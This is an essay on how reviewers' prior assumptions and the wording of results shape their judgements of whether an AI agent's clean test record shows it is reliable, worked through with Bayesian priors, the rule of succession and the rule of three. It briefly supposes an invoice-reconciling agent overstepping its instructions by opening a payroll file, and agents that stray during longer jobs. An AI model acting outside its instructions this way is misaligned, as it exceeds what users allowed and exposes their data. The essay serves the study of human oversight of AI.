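# How framing and prior assumptions shape human judgements of AI reliability from evaluation results

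## What does a reviewer infer from a record of successes and failures?

Before an organisation deploys an AI system, somebody usually tests it and counts how often it fails. Other people then use that count to decide whether the system is reliable enough for the job. The count alone isn't enough to decide this, so they also need an assumption about how reliable the system was likely to be before it was tested. They usually read somebody else's description of the count, and both the assumption and the description can change their judgement. People with different experience may reasonably start from different assumptions, but a change in wording alone should not change their judgement.

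*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by the research institute Data & Society, describes AI agents as systems that turn a user's high-level goal into a plan and carry it out by browsing websites, running code or editing documents. Because the agent chooses how to reach the goal, its actions can drift from what the user asked for. Suppose a company wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices. Testers give it 50 tasks and, on each one, check only whether it acts outside its instructions, for instance by opening a payroll file that nobody told it to open. It never does. The company now wants to use the agent for 1,000 runs. Two competent reviewers, Ruth and Daniel, both read the result correctly, but Ruth finds it reassuring and Daniel doesn't.

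Each of the 50 tasks is a trial, and the outcomes together make up the record, here 50 successes and no failures. A trial counts as a success if the agent kept to its instructions, even if it made mistakes with the invoices. The failure rate is the probability that the agent fails on one trial of a given kind, and nobody knows it. The company will put the record into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ruth and Daniel have to judge whether the record supports that argument.

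### What fifty clean tests settle

None of the tests failed. This is a fact about the past, which the reviewers can check by reading the logs.

A clean record over 50 tasks leaves an agent's failure rate uncertain. An agent that never oversteps would produce that record, but one that oversteps occasionally could easily produce it too, just as a fair coin can easily come up heads four times running. The record is much stronger evidence against high failure rates than against low ones, and the reviewers disagree about the low ones.

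Test results don't settle how many times an agent will fail in use. That number depends on the agent's failure rate, the number of runs, and whether the runs resemble the tests. An agent that fails rarely enough to pass all 50 tests may still fail several times in 1,000 runs. And if the testers used tidy invoices from three suppliers, but the company has four hundred suppliers, some of whom send scanned handwriting, the failure rate in use may differ from the rate in testing.

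A success rate pooled over several kinds of trial can hide large differences between them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which committees of three people answered 3,957 questions of the sort that come up in overseeing AI, drawn from eight datasets. Unaided committees got 62.5% right, and committees that saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model got 61.7% right, so the suggestions seem to have made hardly any difference overall. But with the suggestions, accuracy was more than 30 points higher on a dataset about bias and 26.3 points lower on a set of factual questions. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned raters at random, so something other than the suggestions may explain part of these gaps. Whatever the cause, the overall figure would have been a very poor forecast for a job made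 up only of factual questions.

For some properties of AI systems, the gap between test and use is even wider. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can directly measure alignment, which is roughly whether a system behaves as people want it to. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as performance on honesty tests, and must judge what the results imply. The paper warns that an overly optimistic overall safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake. The invoice agent is an easier case because testers can see whether it opens a forbidden file. Even so, its record establishes only that 0% of tests failed, not that the failure rate is zero or that the agent won't fail in use.

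### Where Ruth and Daniel can reasonably differ

Ruth has worked with two earlier versions of this agent on similar paperwork and saw almost no overstepping. She also knows the developer has since given the agent fewer tools. Daniel has spent the past year reviewing agents from other developers, several of which behaved well in short tests but strayed from their tasks during longer jobs. So Ruth and Daniel had each formed a view before considering the 50 tests.

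That view is a prior, meaning how plausible a person finds each possible failure rate before seeing the record. Two people with the same best guess can have quite different priors if one is much surer of it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, prescribes how to combine a prior with a record to get the posterior, which is how plausible each possible failure rate is given the record. The clean tests should move both Ruth and Daniel towards low failure rates, but because their priors differ, 50 trials may not be enough to bring them to agree, especially about rare failures. A much longer record from the same kind of trial would normally narrow the gap, provided that neither had ruled out the true failure rate at the start.

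Some priors are still better than others, and reviewers can argue from evidence about which to prefer. Ruth's depends on the new version resembling the old ones, which Daniel can question. His depends on other developers' agents being a fair guide to this one, which she can dispute. Neither can avoid the argument by claiming to assume nothing, because someone who reads "none out of 50" as "this agent does not fail" also makes a strong assumption.

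Ruth and Daniel might also agree on the failure rate but disagree about whether it is reassuring. If Ruth thinks one stray file access in 1,000 runs is a nuisance and Daniel thinks it is a data breach, they disagree about how much risk to accept, and neither more testing nor a better prior will resolve that.

### When only the wording changes

Now suppose that Ruth and Daniel share a prior and a tolerance for risk, but Ruth's copy of the safety case reads "the agent kept to its instructions in all 50 tests" and Daniel's reads "the agent broke its instructions in none of 50 tests". If their verdicts differ because of this wording, the cause is framing, a change in how someone describes or introduces the same information. Philosophers and psychologists call pairs like this attribute frames, which Fisher (2020) defines in *Meaning and framing* as pairs of sentences that use contradictory expressions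 to ascribe the same property to the same thing. Attribute frames shift people's opinions. For example, *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components in Static and Dynamic Descriptions* reports that people generally think better of a course, and are more inclined to attend it, when they hear that it has a 60% success rate than when they hear that it has a 40% failure rate.

Framing effects are usually judged irrational. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice, and called this principle an "essential condition for a theory of choice that claims normative status". Gerd Gigerenzer quotes the phrase in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), but rejects the principle as a general norm of rational behaviour. The dispute is about what "equivalent" means. *Information Leakage from Logically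 Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that a framing effect is a mistake only if the two descriptions are equivalent in information as well as true in the same circumstances. Two descriptions are equivalent in information when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker picked.

A speaker's choice of words often conveys extra information. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people were more likely to call a cup with liquid up to the halfway mark "half empty" if it had started out full, and that listeners who heard "half empty" tended to infer, correctly, that it had. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, asked whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect by themselves. Their 414 students read about a high-school basketball player with a "quite unusual" record. Those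 who read that he made 40% of his shots rated his value to a college team at 4.93 on a scale from 0 to 10, while those who read that he missed 60% rated it at 3.42, which is the standard framing effect. A separate set of students read the same descriptions but, instead of rating the player, guessed how a typical player shoots. Those who had read "made" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who had read "missed" guessed 49%.

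The researchers passed each guess on to a new student. These students all read the player's figures both ways, as 40% made and 60% missed. Yet they rated him at 5.50 if their guess came from someone who had read the "made" wording, and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read the "missed" wording. So the wording seems to work at least partly by changing people's idea of what is normal, which is close to changing their prior. The difference between the guesses was modest, and it fell just short of conventional significance when the researchers put back eight excluded answers. In a second experiment, people who knew basketball well showed a weaker framing effect, as one would expect if they already had a firm idea of what is normal. None of the students in the first experiment had to work out an unknown failure rate from a short record, so applying the result to safety cases relies on an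 analogy, though I think a fairly close one.

When Daniel reads that the agent "broke its instructions in none of 50 tests", he might wonder whether the testers had expected breaches. If the writer knew the agent well and chose the words freely, Daniel can learn a little about the agent from the wording, and some extra doubt is reasonable. If a reporting template dictated the words, he learns nothing from them. If the company picked the phrasing most likely to win approval, he learns something about the company. In the basketball experiment, the researchers assigned the wording at random, so the students could learn nothing about typical players from it, although their inference would have been sensible in ordinary conversation.

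People can also notice what a sentence implies and decline to believe it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied statements such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys are the standard. Participants who were better at picking up such implications were more likely to accept them. But those who said the statements had influenced their answer were less affected, at least when there was a familiar stereotype to discount. The statements compared groups of people and gave no success rates, so the result applies only indirectly to reliability figures.

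*Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* separates equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in different ways, from emphasis framing, which presents different true facts. If one version of the safety case mentions that every test lasted ten minutes and the other omits it, the versions differ in emphasis, and the two reviewers ought to judge differently because they have different information. The two kinds of framing can be hard to tell apart. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, people choose between programmes against a deadly disease, and one option is that 200 people "are saved". *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that this option doesn't state what happens to the other 400, and that stating it radically changes the framing effect.

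### Why the reviewer's judgement matters

AI safety depends heavily on people in Ruth and Daniel's position. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, make this case with academic colleagues in a 2026 paper, *AI alignment is a human problem*. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgement enters at every stage of making a system behave as people want. People curate the training data, express the preferences from which the system learns, audit the system, and monitor it while it works. The paper names five bottlenecks in this supervision. People's judgements are biased and vary with context, people disagree about values, and they have limited attention and can review only a limited number of cases. They also have limited ability to work out what would have happened if things had been different (counterfactual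 reasoning), and they struggle to check work beyond their own expertise.

Reviewers especially need counterfactual reasoning to interpret a clean record, because they have to ask how likely 50 clean tests would have been if the agent sometimes overstepped.

The paper argues for a research programme and describes the cognitive side of these judgements as strikingly under-examined. In measurements by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were right on 62.5% of questions, about as often as the comparison AI model, which was right on 65.3%. Neither figure estimates how good professional reviewers are, because the raters came from an online panel and the researchers had picked tasks that a screening model found hard. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so they had something to add. They lost much of that advantage once they saw the model's suggestions. On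 the questions that the model got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 36.7% unaided and 20.6% with the list of candidate answers. Giving reviewers an AI assistant is therefore not a simple way to improve weak judgement.

UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "idiosyncratic priors", along with limited attention and cognitive biases, as reasons why human raters introduce systematic error. That is fair for the setting the agenda covers, where raters score outputs whose quality is in principle knowable. In a safety review, though, an unusual prior may be the most useful thing a reviewer brings, as Daniel's would be if his year with other agents is a good guide to this one. But he has to state it, because if he reports only that he is not reassured, Ruth cannot tell whether his doubt comes from those other agents or from the word "broke".

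## How far does the assumed prior change what the same record shows?

After 50 clean tests, the estimated chance that the invoice agent gets through its next 1,000 runs without overstepping can be 5% or 98%, depending on the prior.

### Combining a prior with a record

If the agent has the same chance p of failing each task, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of 50 clean tests is (1 − p)⁵⁰. An agent that oversteps on one task in ten would pass all 50 tests only about 0.5% of the time. One that oversteps on one task in a hundred would pass them all about 60% of the time, and one that oversteps on one in a thousand, about 95%. So 50 clean tests come close to ruling out a failure rate of 10%, but they do little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

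Real tests often break the two conditions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses benchmarks whose questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. If the passage is hard for a model, the model will tend to get several of those questions wrong. Similarly, the company would learn less from 50 invoices from three suppliers than from 50 unrelated invoices.

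To apply Bayes' rule, a reviewer takes the plausibility of each failure rate p before the tests, multiplies it by the chance of the record at that rate, and rescales the results to add up to one. For a record of r failures and s successes, that chance is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Statisticians usually pick a prior with a matching shape, the beta prior. Under Beta(a, b), the plausibility of p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents and gives pᵃ⁺ʳ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ˢ⁻¹, which is the shape of Beta(a + r, b + s).

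The reviewer updates the prior by adding the r observed failures to a and the s observed successes to b. The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of a failures and b successes, though neither has to be a whole number. The chance that the next trial fails is the mean of the posterior, (a + r) / (a + b + r + s).

Suppose Ruth treats her experience with earlier versions of the agent as worth half a failure in 400 tasks, or Beta(0.5, 399.5). Daniel treats his year with other developers' agents as worth two failures in 40, or Beta(2, 38). Before the tests, Ruth puts the chance of failure on any one task at 0.125%, and Daniel puts it at 5%. After 50 clean tests, Ruth's posterior is Beta(0.5, 449.5), with a mean of 0.11%, and Daniel's is Beta(2, 88), with a mean of 2.2%. Daniel's estimate moved much more because Ruth already expected the tests to go well, but he still thinks a failure is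 twenty times as likely as she does. Averaging (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ over each posterior, where p is the chance of failure on one task, gives a 56% chance of 1,000 clean runs for Ruth and 0.7% for Daniel.

Larger values of a and b make a prior harder to shift. Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, an introduction for reliability engineers, gives Beta(2, 3) and Beta(20, 30) as examples of priors with the same average, 40%, but different amounts of confidence. If these were priors for a failure rate, 50 clean tests would lower the average of Beta(2, 3) to 3.6%, but that of Beta(20, 30) only to 20%. Botts also finds no consistent choice of beta prior in published reliability studies. Three of the examples, written with failures first, are Beta(1, 3), Beta(0.8, 7.2) and Beta(0.5, 27.3). Those engineers were studying different systems, so they had reason to choose different priors. But a reviewer who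 borrowed one of the three for the invoice agent would get an average failure rate of 1.9%, 1.4% or 0.6% from the same 50 clean tests, depending on the study.

### The rule of succession

Someone who doesn't want to favour any failure rate might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. This is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). With it, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), a formula called the rule of succession. After 50 trials without a failure, the next has a 51/52 chance of success and a 1/52 chance of failure, or about 1.9%.

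Thomas Bayes posed the problem in terms of balls on a table, and Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, use his picture to reach the formula without calculus. The first ball rolled serves as a marker. Another ball is then rolled for each test, and the test counts as a failure if its ball stops to the left of the marker. After 50 clean tests, all 50 balls are to the right of the marker. The 51 balls on the table leave 52 gaps, counting the space at each end. For someone who knows only the balls' order, the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. Only one gap is to the left of the marker, so the chance that the next test fails is 1/52.

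The balls also give the chance of a long clean run. An agent passes 50 tests and then 1,000 runs only if the marker is the leftmost of 1,051 balls, which has a chance of 1/1,051. It passes the first 50 tests only if the marker is the leftmost of 51 balls, which has a chance of 1/51. Dividing the first chance by the second shows that an agent that has passed 50 tests has a 51/1,051 chance, or about 4.9%, of passing another 1,000 runs.

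A reviewer could not have worked out the 4.9% from the 1.9% alone. If the agent's failure rate were definitely 1.9%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be about four in a billion. Nearly all of the 4.9% comes from the possibility that the failure rate is much lower than its average. Anyone forecasting long use therefore needs the whole posterior, because the best estimate alone leaves out the low failure rates that matter most to the forecast.

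Bayes's friend Richard Price published his solution in 1764, after Bayes had died. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) presents evidence that Bayes had his basic results by 1749. He may have been answering the philosopher David Hume, who asked in 1748 how anyone could justify inferring the future from the past. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the method in 1774, apparently independently, and later applied it to the sunrise. He dated the start of history to 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day.

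This calculation has attracted a lot of ridicule, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Laplace meant the rule for someone who knows only the count. Augustus De Morgan, the English logician who popularised Laplace's work, considered 100 instances that had all gone the same way, with 1,000 still to come. The rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining instances going that way too. De Morgan admitted that this conflicts with what people expect, and explained that the rule's probabilities were minima, which other knowledge could raise. For an AI agent, other knowledge can also lower them. Daniel's experience lowers the chance of 1,000 clean runs from 4.9% to 0.7%.

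The rule doesn't need an endless series of trials with a fixed but unknown probability behind them, although some had worried that it did. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad got the same answers for a finite collection, such as all the ravens in the world, by treating every possible number of black ravens as equally likely. Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had already shown this in 1799.

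Other critics questioned the assumption that all failure rates are equally plausible. The economist John Maynard Keynes, for example, asked whether people who know no Arabic should give every Arabic sentence an even chance of being true. Zabell concludes that possibilities are equally probable when someone judges them to be. On that view, choosing the uniform prior is a judgement like any other, and a reviewer who uses it has to be willing to defend it.

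### Four priors for the same fifty tests

The uniform prior is odd for an invoice agent because it makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below 50%, and gives only a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that assumptions like these are inappropriate in most cases where a bad event is possible but hasn't yet happened.

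Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, offered a different default. *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008) describes his general principle for deriving priors from Fisher information, a measure of how much a test can reveal about an unknown quantity. Its appeal is that people reach the same conclusions whether they express the unknown as a failure rate or as odds. For a failure rate, the principle produces Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has more weight near 0 and 100% than in the middle. Under this prior, the chance that the failure rate is below 1% is 6.4% before any testing, and after 50 clean tests the chance that the next one fails is 0.5/51, or 1.0%.

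Beta(0, 0) goes further in the same direction. Statisticians call it the Haldane prior, after the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. It adds nothing to the observed counts, so the estimate is the share of trials that failed. However, the prior puts so much weight near failure rates of 0 and 1 that its total is infinite. If the record has no failures, the total stays infinite after the update, so strictly speaking there is no posterior. A reviewer can instead use Beta(0.1, 0.1), then Beta(0.01, 0.01) and so on. The estimated chance of failure then shrinks towards zero, so anyone who takes a clean record as proof of a perfect agent is in effect using the Haldane prior.

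Winkler and colleagues show how much the choice of prior matters with a medical example, in which none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists use to make images clearer. They used Beta(a, a) priors, which people choose because they are supposed to have little effect on the answer. With a = 1, the reaction rate had a 95% chance of being below 1.8%. As they lowered a towards 0, that upper limit fell as close to zero as they liked.

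In 1932 Haldane also proposed a prior that puts some probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly over all other possible rates. The uniform and Jeffreys priors give a rate of exactly zero no probability, and no number of clean tests can change that. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, work through the case where half of the prior probability is on zero. For an invoice agent, this prior might appeal to a reviewer who thinks the agent may have no way to open the payroll folder, though whether a safety argument could defend giving that possibility a probability of one half is a separate question.

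With this mixed prior, an agent that cannot fail is certain to pass 50 tests. An agent that can fail, and whose failure rate could equally well be anything, has a 1/51 chance of passing them. The clean record therefore favours perfection by 51 to 1. A reviewer who started at even odds is now 51/52, or 98%, sure that the failure rate is zero. The next trial fails only if the agent is imperfect, which has a chance of 1/52, and also happens to fail this time, which has a chance of another 1/52. Multiplying them gives 1 in 2,704, or about 0.04%. (Haldane's own formula was missing a term, probably through a printing error, and would give twice this figure.)

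After 50 clean tests, the four priors give these results:

| Prior | Next trial fails | No failure in the next 1,000 runs | Next trial fails, if trial 51 was a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.9% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1.0% | 22% | 2.9% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0), as a limit | 0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Mixed, half on zero and half uniform | 0.04% | 98% | 3.8% |

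Readers can check the figures for 1,000 runs with a calculator. The uniform prior gives 51/1,051, and the Jeffreys prior gives very close to the square root of 50.25/1,050.25. For the mixed prior, the 51/52 chance that the agent is perfect contributes 98.1%, and the 1/52 chance that it is imperfect, multiplied by 51/1,051, adds 0.1%.

The choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors matters little to someone who wants the agent to handle one more invoice, since a 1.9% and a 1.0% chance of failure would probably lead to the same decision. It matters more over 1,000 runs, where the chance of no failures is 1 in 20 under the uniform prior and better than 1 in 5 under the Jeffreys prior. Adding some prior probability that the agent never fails raises that chance to near certainty.

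Even a small prior belief in perfection raises the forecast considerably. If a reviewer puts 10% of the prior on a zero failure rate instead of half, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is still 86%. With only 1% on zero it is 37%, compared with 4.9% for someone who rules perfection out. So two reviewers could both call a perfect agent very unlikely, and think they agreed, but make very different forecasts.

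The 98% also depends on how often the reviewer expects an imperfect agent to fail. The uniform half of the mixed prior makes a failure rate near 90% as plausible as one near 1%, so 50 clean tests are strong evidence against imperfection. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula that can represent imperfect agents that rarely fail. If the reviewer expects an imperfect agent to fail on about 1% of tasks (a Beta(1, 100) prior), the record is only 1.5 times as likely under a perfect agent as under an imperfect one. The chance of 1,000 clean runs then drops from 98% to 65%, even though the prior still gives a 50% chance that the failure rate is zero.

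### When the fifty-first test fails

Suppose the testers run one more task, and this time the agent opens the payroll file. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next trial fails roughly doubles, from 1/52 to 2/53, or 3.8%. Under the Jeffreys prior, it roughly triples, to 2.9%.

An agent with a failure rate of zero could never have opened the file, so the failure rules out that half of the mixed prior and leaves only the uniform half. The chance that the next trial fails rises from 0.04% to 3.8%, the same figure as under the uniform prior. The chance of 1,000 clean runs falls from 98% to 0.24%.

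One failure can therefore rationally overturn a good record for a reviewer who thought the agent might be perfect. A colleague with a uniform prior might accuse this reviewer of panicking over a single incident, but both are following Bayes' rule and they now agree about the agent. The reviewer's confidence before the failure is more open to criticism than the update that followed. How people respond to a single failure is an empirical question, but a dramatic change of mind doesn't by itself show that they have reasoned badly.

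The jump is much smaller for the reviewer who expected imperfect agents to fail on about 1% of tasks. That reviewer's estimate rises fivefold, from 0.26% to 1.3%. The failure still shows that the agent isn't perfect, but the reviewer already considered it plausible that an agent could fail occasionally and still pass 50 tests.

### A bound that needs no prior

Reviewers who can't agree on a prior may look for a method that doesn't need one, but the usual error bars for a success rate don't work when the record has no failures. They rely on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples, and their width depends on the observed success rate multiplied by the failure rate. If the failure rate is zero, so is the width, which wrongly suggests certainty.

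Bowyer and colleagues argue that these error bars are unreliable for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations with 100 questions, bars meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from a uniform prior did well in the same comparison, but that prior was correct by design because the researchers had drawn the true accuracies from a uniform distribution. They also ran simulations with other distributions.

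A better approach for a clean record is to work out which failure rates would have made it surprising. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 5.8%, so an agent with a higher failure rate would pass all 50 tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper confidence bound. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound after n clean trials is roughly 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives 6% for 50 tests.

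The rule became well known through a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The 1995 paper gives the rule as a formula for more than 30 patients.

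Ruth and Daniel will both get 5.8%, because the calculation uses only the chance of the record at each failure rate, and they agree about that. The 95% describes how the method performs over many evaluations. If testers calculated a bound this way after every evaluation, adjusting the calculation when there were failures, the bound would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. Ruth and Daniel disagree about the chance that this particular agent's failure rate is below 5.8%, which depends on a prior. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly confuse this chance with the method's 95%.

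With a uniform prior the mix-up is almost harmless, since there is then a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 5.7%. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that, of the usual priors meant to add little information, only the uniform prior and one by the economist Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% level is 3.8%. With the mixed prior it is zero, because the reviewer is 98% sure that the agent is perfect.

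People also misuse the rule to forecast failures. If none of n trials failed, they take three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of failures in the next n. Tuyl and colleagues explain that the limit of three applies to the average number of failures, and that the actual number can be higher by chance. With a uniform prior and a long series of trials, the chance of three or fewer failures is about 94%, and of four or fewer about 97%. They suggest a "rule of four" for such forecasts.

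The invoice agent would have to pass about 3,000 tests without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to one in 1,000 runs. Even that might not be enough for a company that can't tolerate any failure, because an agent with exactly that failure rate would complete 1,000 runs without a failure only 37% of the time.

Using an upper bound as an estimate can make people less careful, even though it may look cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To judge how likely she was to be ill, her parents needed the test's false-alarm rate. If they had used the upper bound from the rule of three, 3/13,000, they would have put the chance that she had the disorder at less than 2%. Instead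 they consulted medical experts and chose a prior of Beta(1, 999), which gave an average false-alarm rate of 1/14,000 and a chance of just over 5%. Assuming the higher rate would have made the one real warning easier to dismiss. A reviewer who used an upper bound as the false-alarm rate of a system that monitors AI agents would make the same mistake.

Upper bounds also become harder to interpret when analysts combine them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism then compounds beyond the 5% level used in the rule of three. Suppose a safety case covers five hazards, each with 50 clean tests. The rule of three gives each hazard an upper bound of 6%, and the five bounds add up to 30%, but it is very unlikely that all five failure rates are as high as their bounds.

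### When the prior stops mattering

Under a beta prior, the chance that the next trial fails is a weighted average of the failure rate expected under the prior and the observed failure rate. The weights are a + b for the prior and the number of trials for the record. If the agent had overstepped in 100 of 500 tests, the choice between these priors would barely matter, because the uniform, Jeffreys and mixed priors would all give 20.1% and the Haldane prior would give 20%.

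Confident priors take longer to wash out. With 100 failures in 500 tests, Daniel's estimate would be 18.9%, but Ruth's would be only 11.2%, since she counts her experience as worth 400 tasks. After 1,000 failures in 5,000 tests, they would be at 19.9% and 18.5%. (By then Ruth should have noticed that the new version is nothing like the old ones, and stopped counting her experience with them.)

The prior also makes no difference to some comparisons. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, shows that ranking models by their estimates under a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by average score, however few trials each model has. This is because, for a fixed number of trials, one more success always raises both figures. A reader can therefore ignore the uniform prior when asking only which of two agents did better on the same 50 tasks, but not when judging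 whether the better one is good enough.

With a clean record, the observed share of failures is zero, so the whole estimate comes from the prior. The estimate is a / (a + b + n), so the uniform prior's figure stays about twice the Jeffreys prior's, whether the agent has passed 50 tests or 50,000. A few failures would bring the two figures together much faster than more clean tests would. After 5 failures in 5,000 trials, the uniform prior gives 0.12% and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.11%. The ratio of the uniform prior's estimate to the mixed prior's grows as clean tests accumulate. After 50 clean tests, the uniform estimate is 52 times the mixed one, and after 10,000 it is about 10,000 times as large.

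All of these estimates get smaller as the clean record gets longer, and for a fixed amount of use the disagreement eventually stops mattering. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 runs are all clean is 91% with the uniform prior, 95% with the Jeffreys prior and more than 99.99% with the mixed prior. But a company whose agent has such a good record may well use it more. Over a million runs, the chances of no failure are 1%, 10% and 99.99%, and the reviewers disagree about as much as they did after 50 tests.

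The choice of prior also changes how much testing looks sufficient. A company that wants its reviewers to be 95% confident that the next 1,000 runs will have no failures needs about 19,000 clean tests if they have a uniform prior, about 9,300 if they have the Jeffreys prior, and 18 if they have the mixed prior.

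## Which prior can a safety argument defend?

A company can cut the testing it needs from 19,000 clean runs to 18 by choosing the right prior, so a company that relies on a prior in its safety case has to explain why a reviewer should accept that prior. The company might argue that its prior is neutral, that experience with similar systems supports it, or that it is the least favourable prior consistent with what the reviewer already believes.

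### Why no prior is neutral

Engineers usually think about rare failures in powers of ten, asking whether a system fails once in a hundred uses, a thousand, or ten thousand. On that scale, the uniform prior is skewed towards high failure rates, although it looks neutral. It puts 90% of its weight on rates above 1 in 10 and only 0.1% on rates below 1 in 1,000.

A reviewer could instead spread the weight evenly over the powers of ten, which makes the prior flat over the logarithm of the failure rate. If the rate can be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1, each of the six powers of ten gets a sixth of the weight, so half the weight lies below 1 in 1,000. After 50 clean tests, this prior gives the invoice agent a 67% chance of 1,000 clean runs, compared with 4.9% under the uniform prior. No prior can be flat over both the failure rate and its logarithm.

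The logarithmic prior also needs a lowest possible failure rate. If the reviewer sets it at 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a million, the forecast drops from 67% to 38%. At 1 in a billion, the forecast is 81%, and it approaches 100% as the minimum approaches zero.

Jeffreys's principle avoids the conflict between scales, but its prior is still a definite opinion about the failure rate. It gives a 2% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a company using it would need a reason to think 2% is about right for an invoice agent.

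Default priors are not reliably cautious either. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) quotes a tutorial that recommends starting with a noninformative prior because its heavy tails tend to make it conservative. Strigini and Wright say this is wrong for systems in which a single failure would be catastrophic. A heavy tail towards zero probability of failure gives the system a good chance of being almost perfect, which makes the forecast more optimistic.

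Bowyer and colleagues' paper and *Don't Pass@k*, both discussed above, use uniform priors. This is reasonable for accuracy on a benchmark, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 100%. It is much harder to justify for rare harmful actions, because the failure rates that matter are all very low and a uniform prior gives almost no weight to that range.

### How far clean tests can go

If the target is modest, the company could test for longer instead of arguing about priors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider much harder targets, such as the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, testers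 would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to get a 95% upper bound of one failure per billion hours.

Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, say that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if its testers know nothing else about it. The rule of succession gives a similar result, with an agent that has passed all 50 of its tests having a 51/101 chance of passing 50 more. Littlewood and Wright think better statistical models would not help much, because the problem is a shortage of evidence.

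Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test failures of a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time.

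An AI developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so it can collect trials much faster than an aircraft manufacturer can. But it needs thousands of realistic tasks and a way to check what the agent did on each one.

### Evidence from similar systems

If there isn't enough testing, someone making a safety case can add evidence about other systems, as Ruth and Daniel both do. Arguments of this general kind are common in certifying critical systems. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists labels for them such as "proven in use" and "stress-tested".

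Littlewood and Wright worked out how much such evidence is worth. In their model, each product in a family has its own failure rate, and nobody knows in advance how much the rates vary within the family. Two products count as similar if a reviewer who has seen neither in operation would have no view about which is more reliable, even though their actual failure rates can differ.

In one example, three earlier products have each handled ten million demands without failing, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. With one of the vaguer priors, the chance that a fourth product will do the same is 6% before any evidence and 75% given the three flawless records. If the only evidence is that the fourth product has itself handled ten million demands without failing, the chance that it will handle another ten million without failing is 96%. With both kinds of evidence, the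 chance is 99%.

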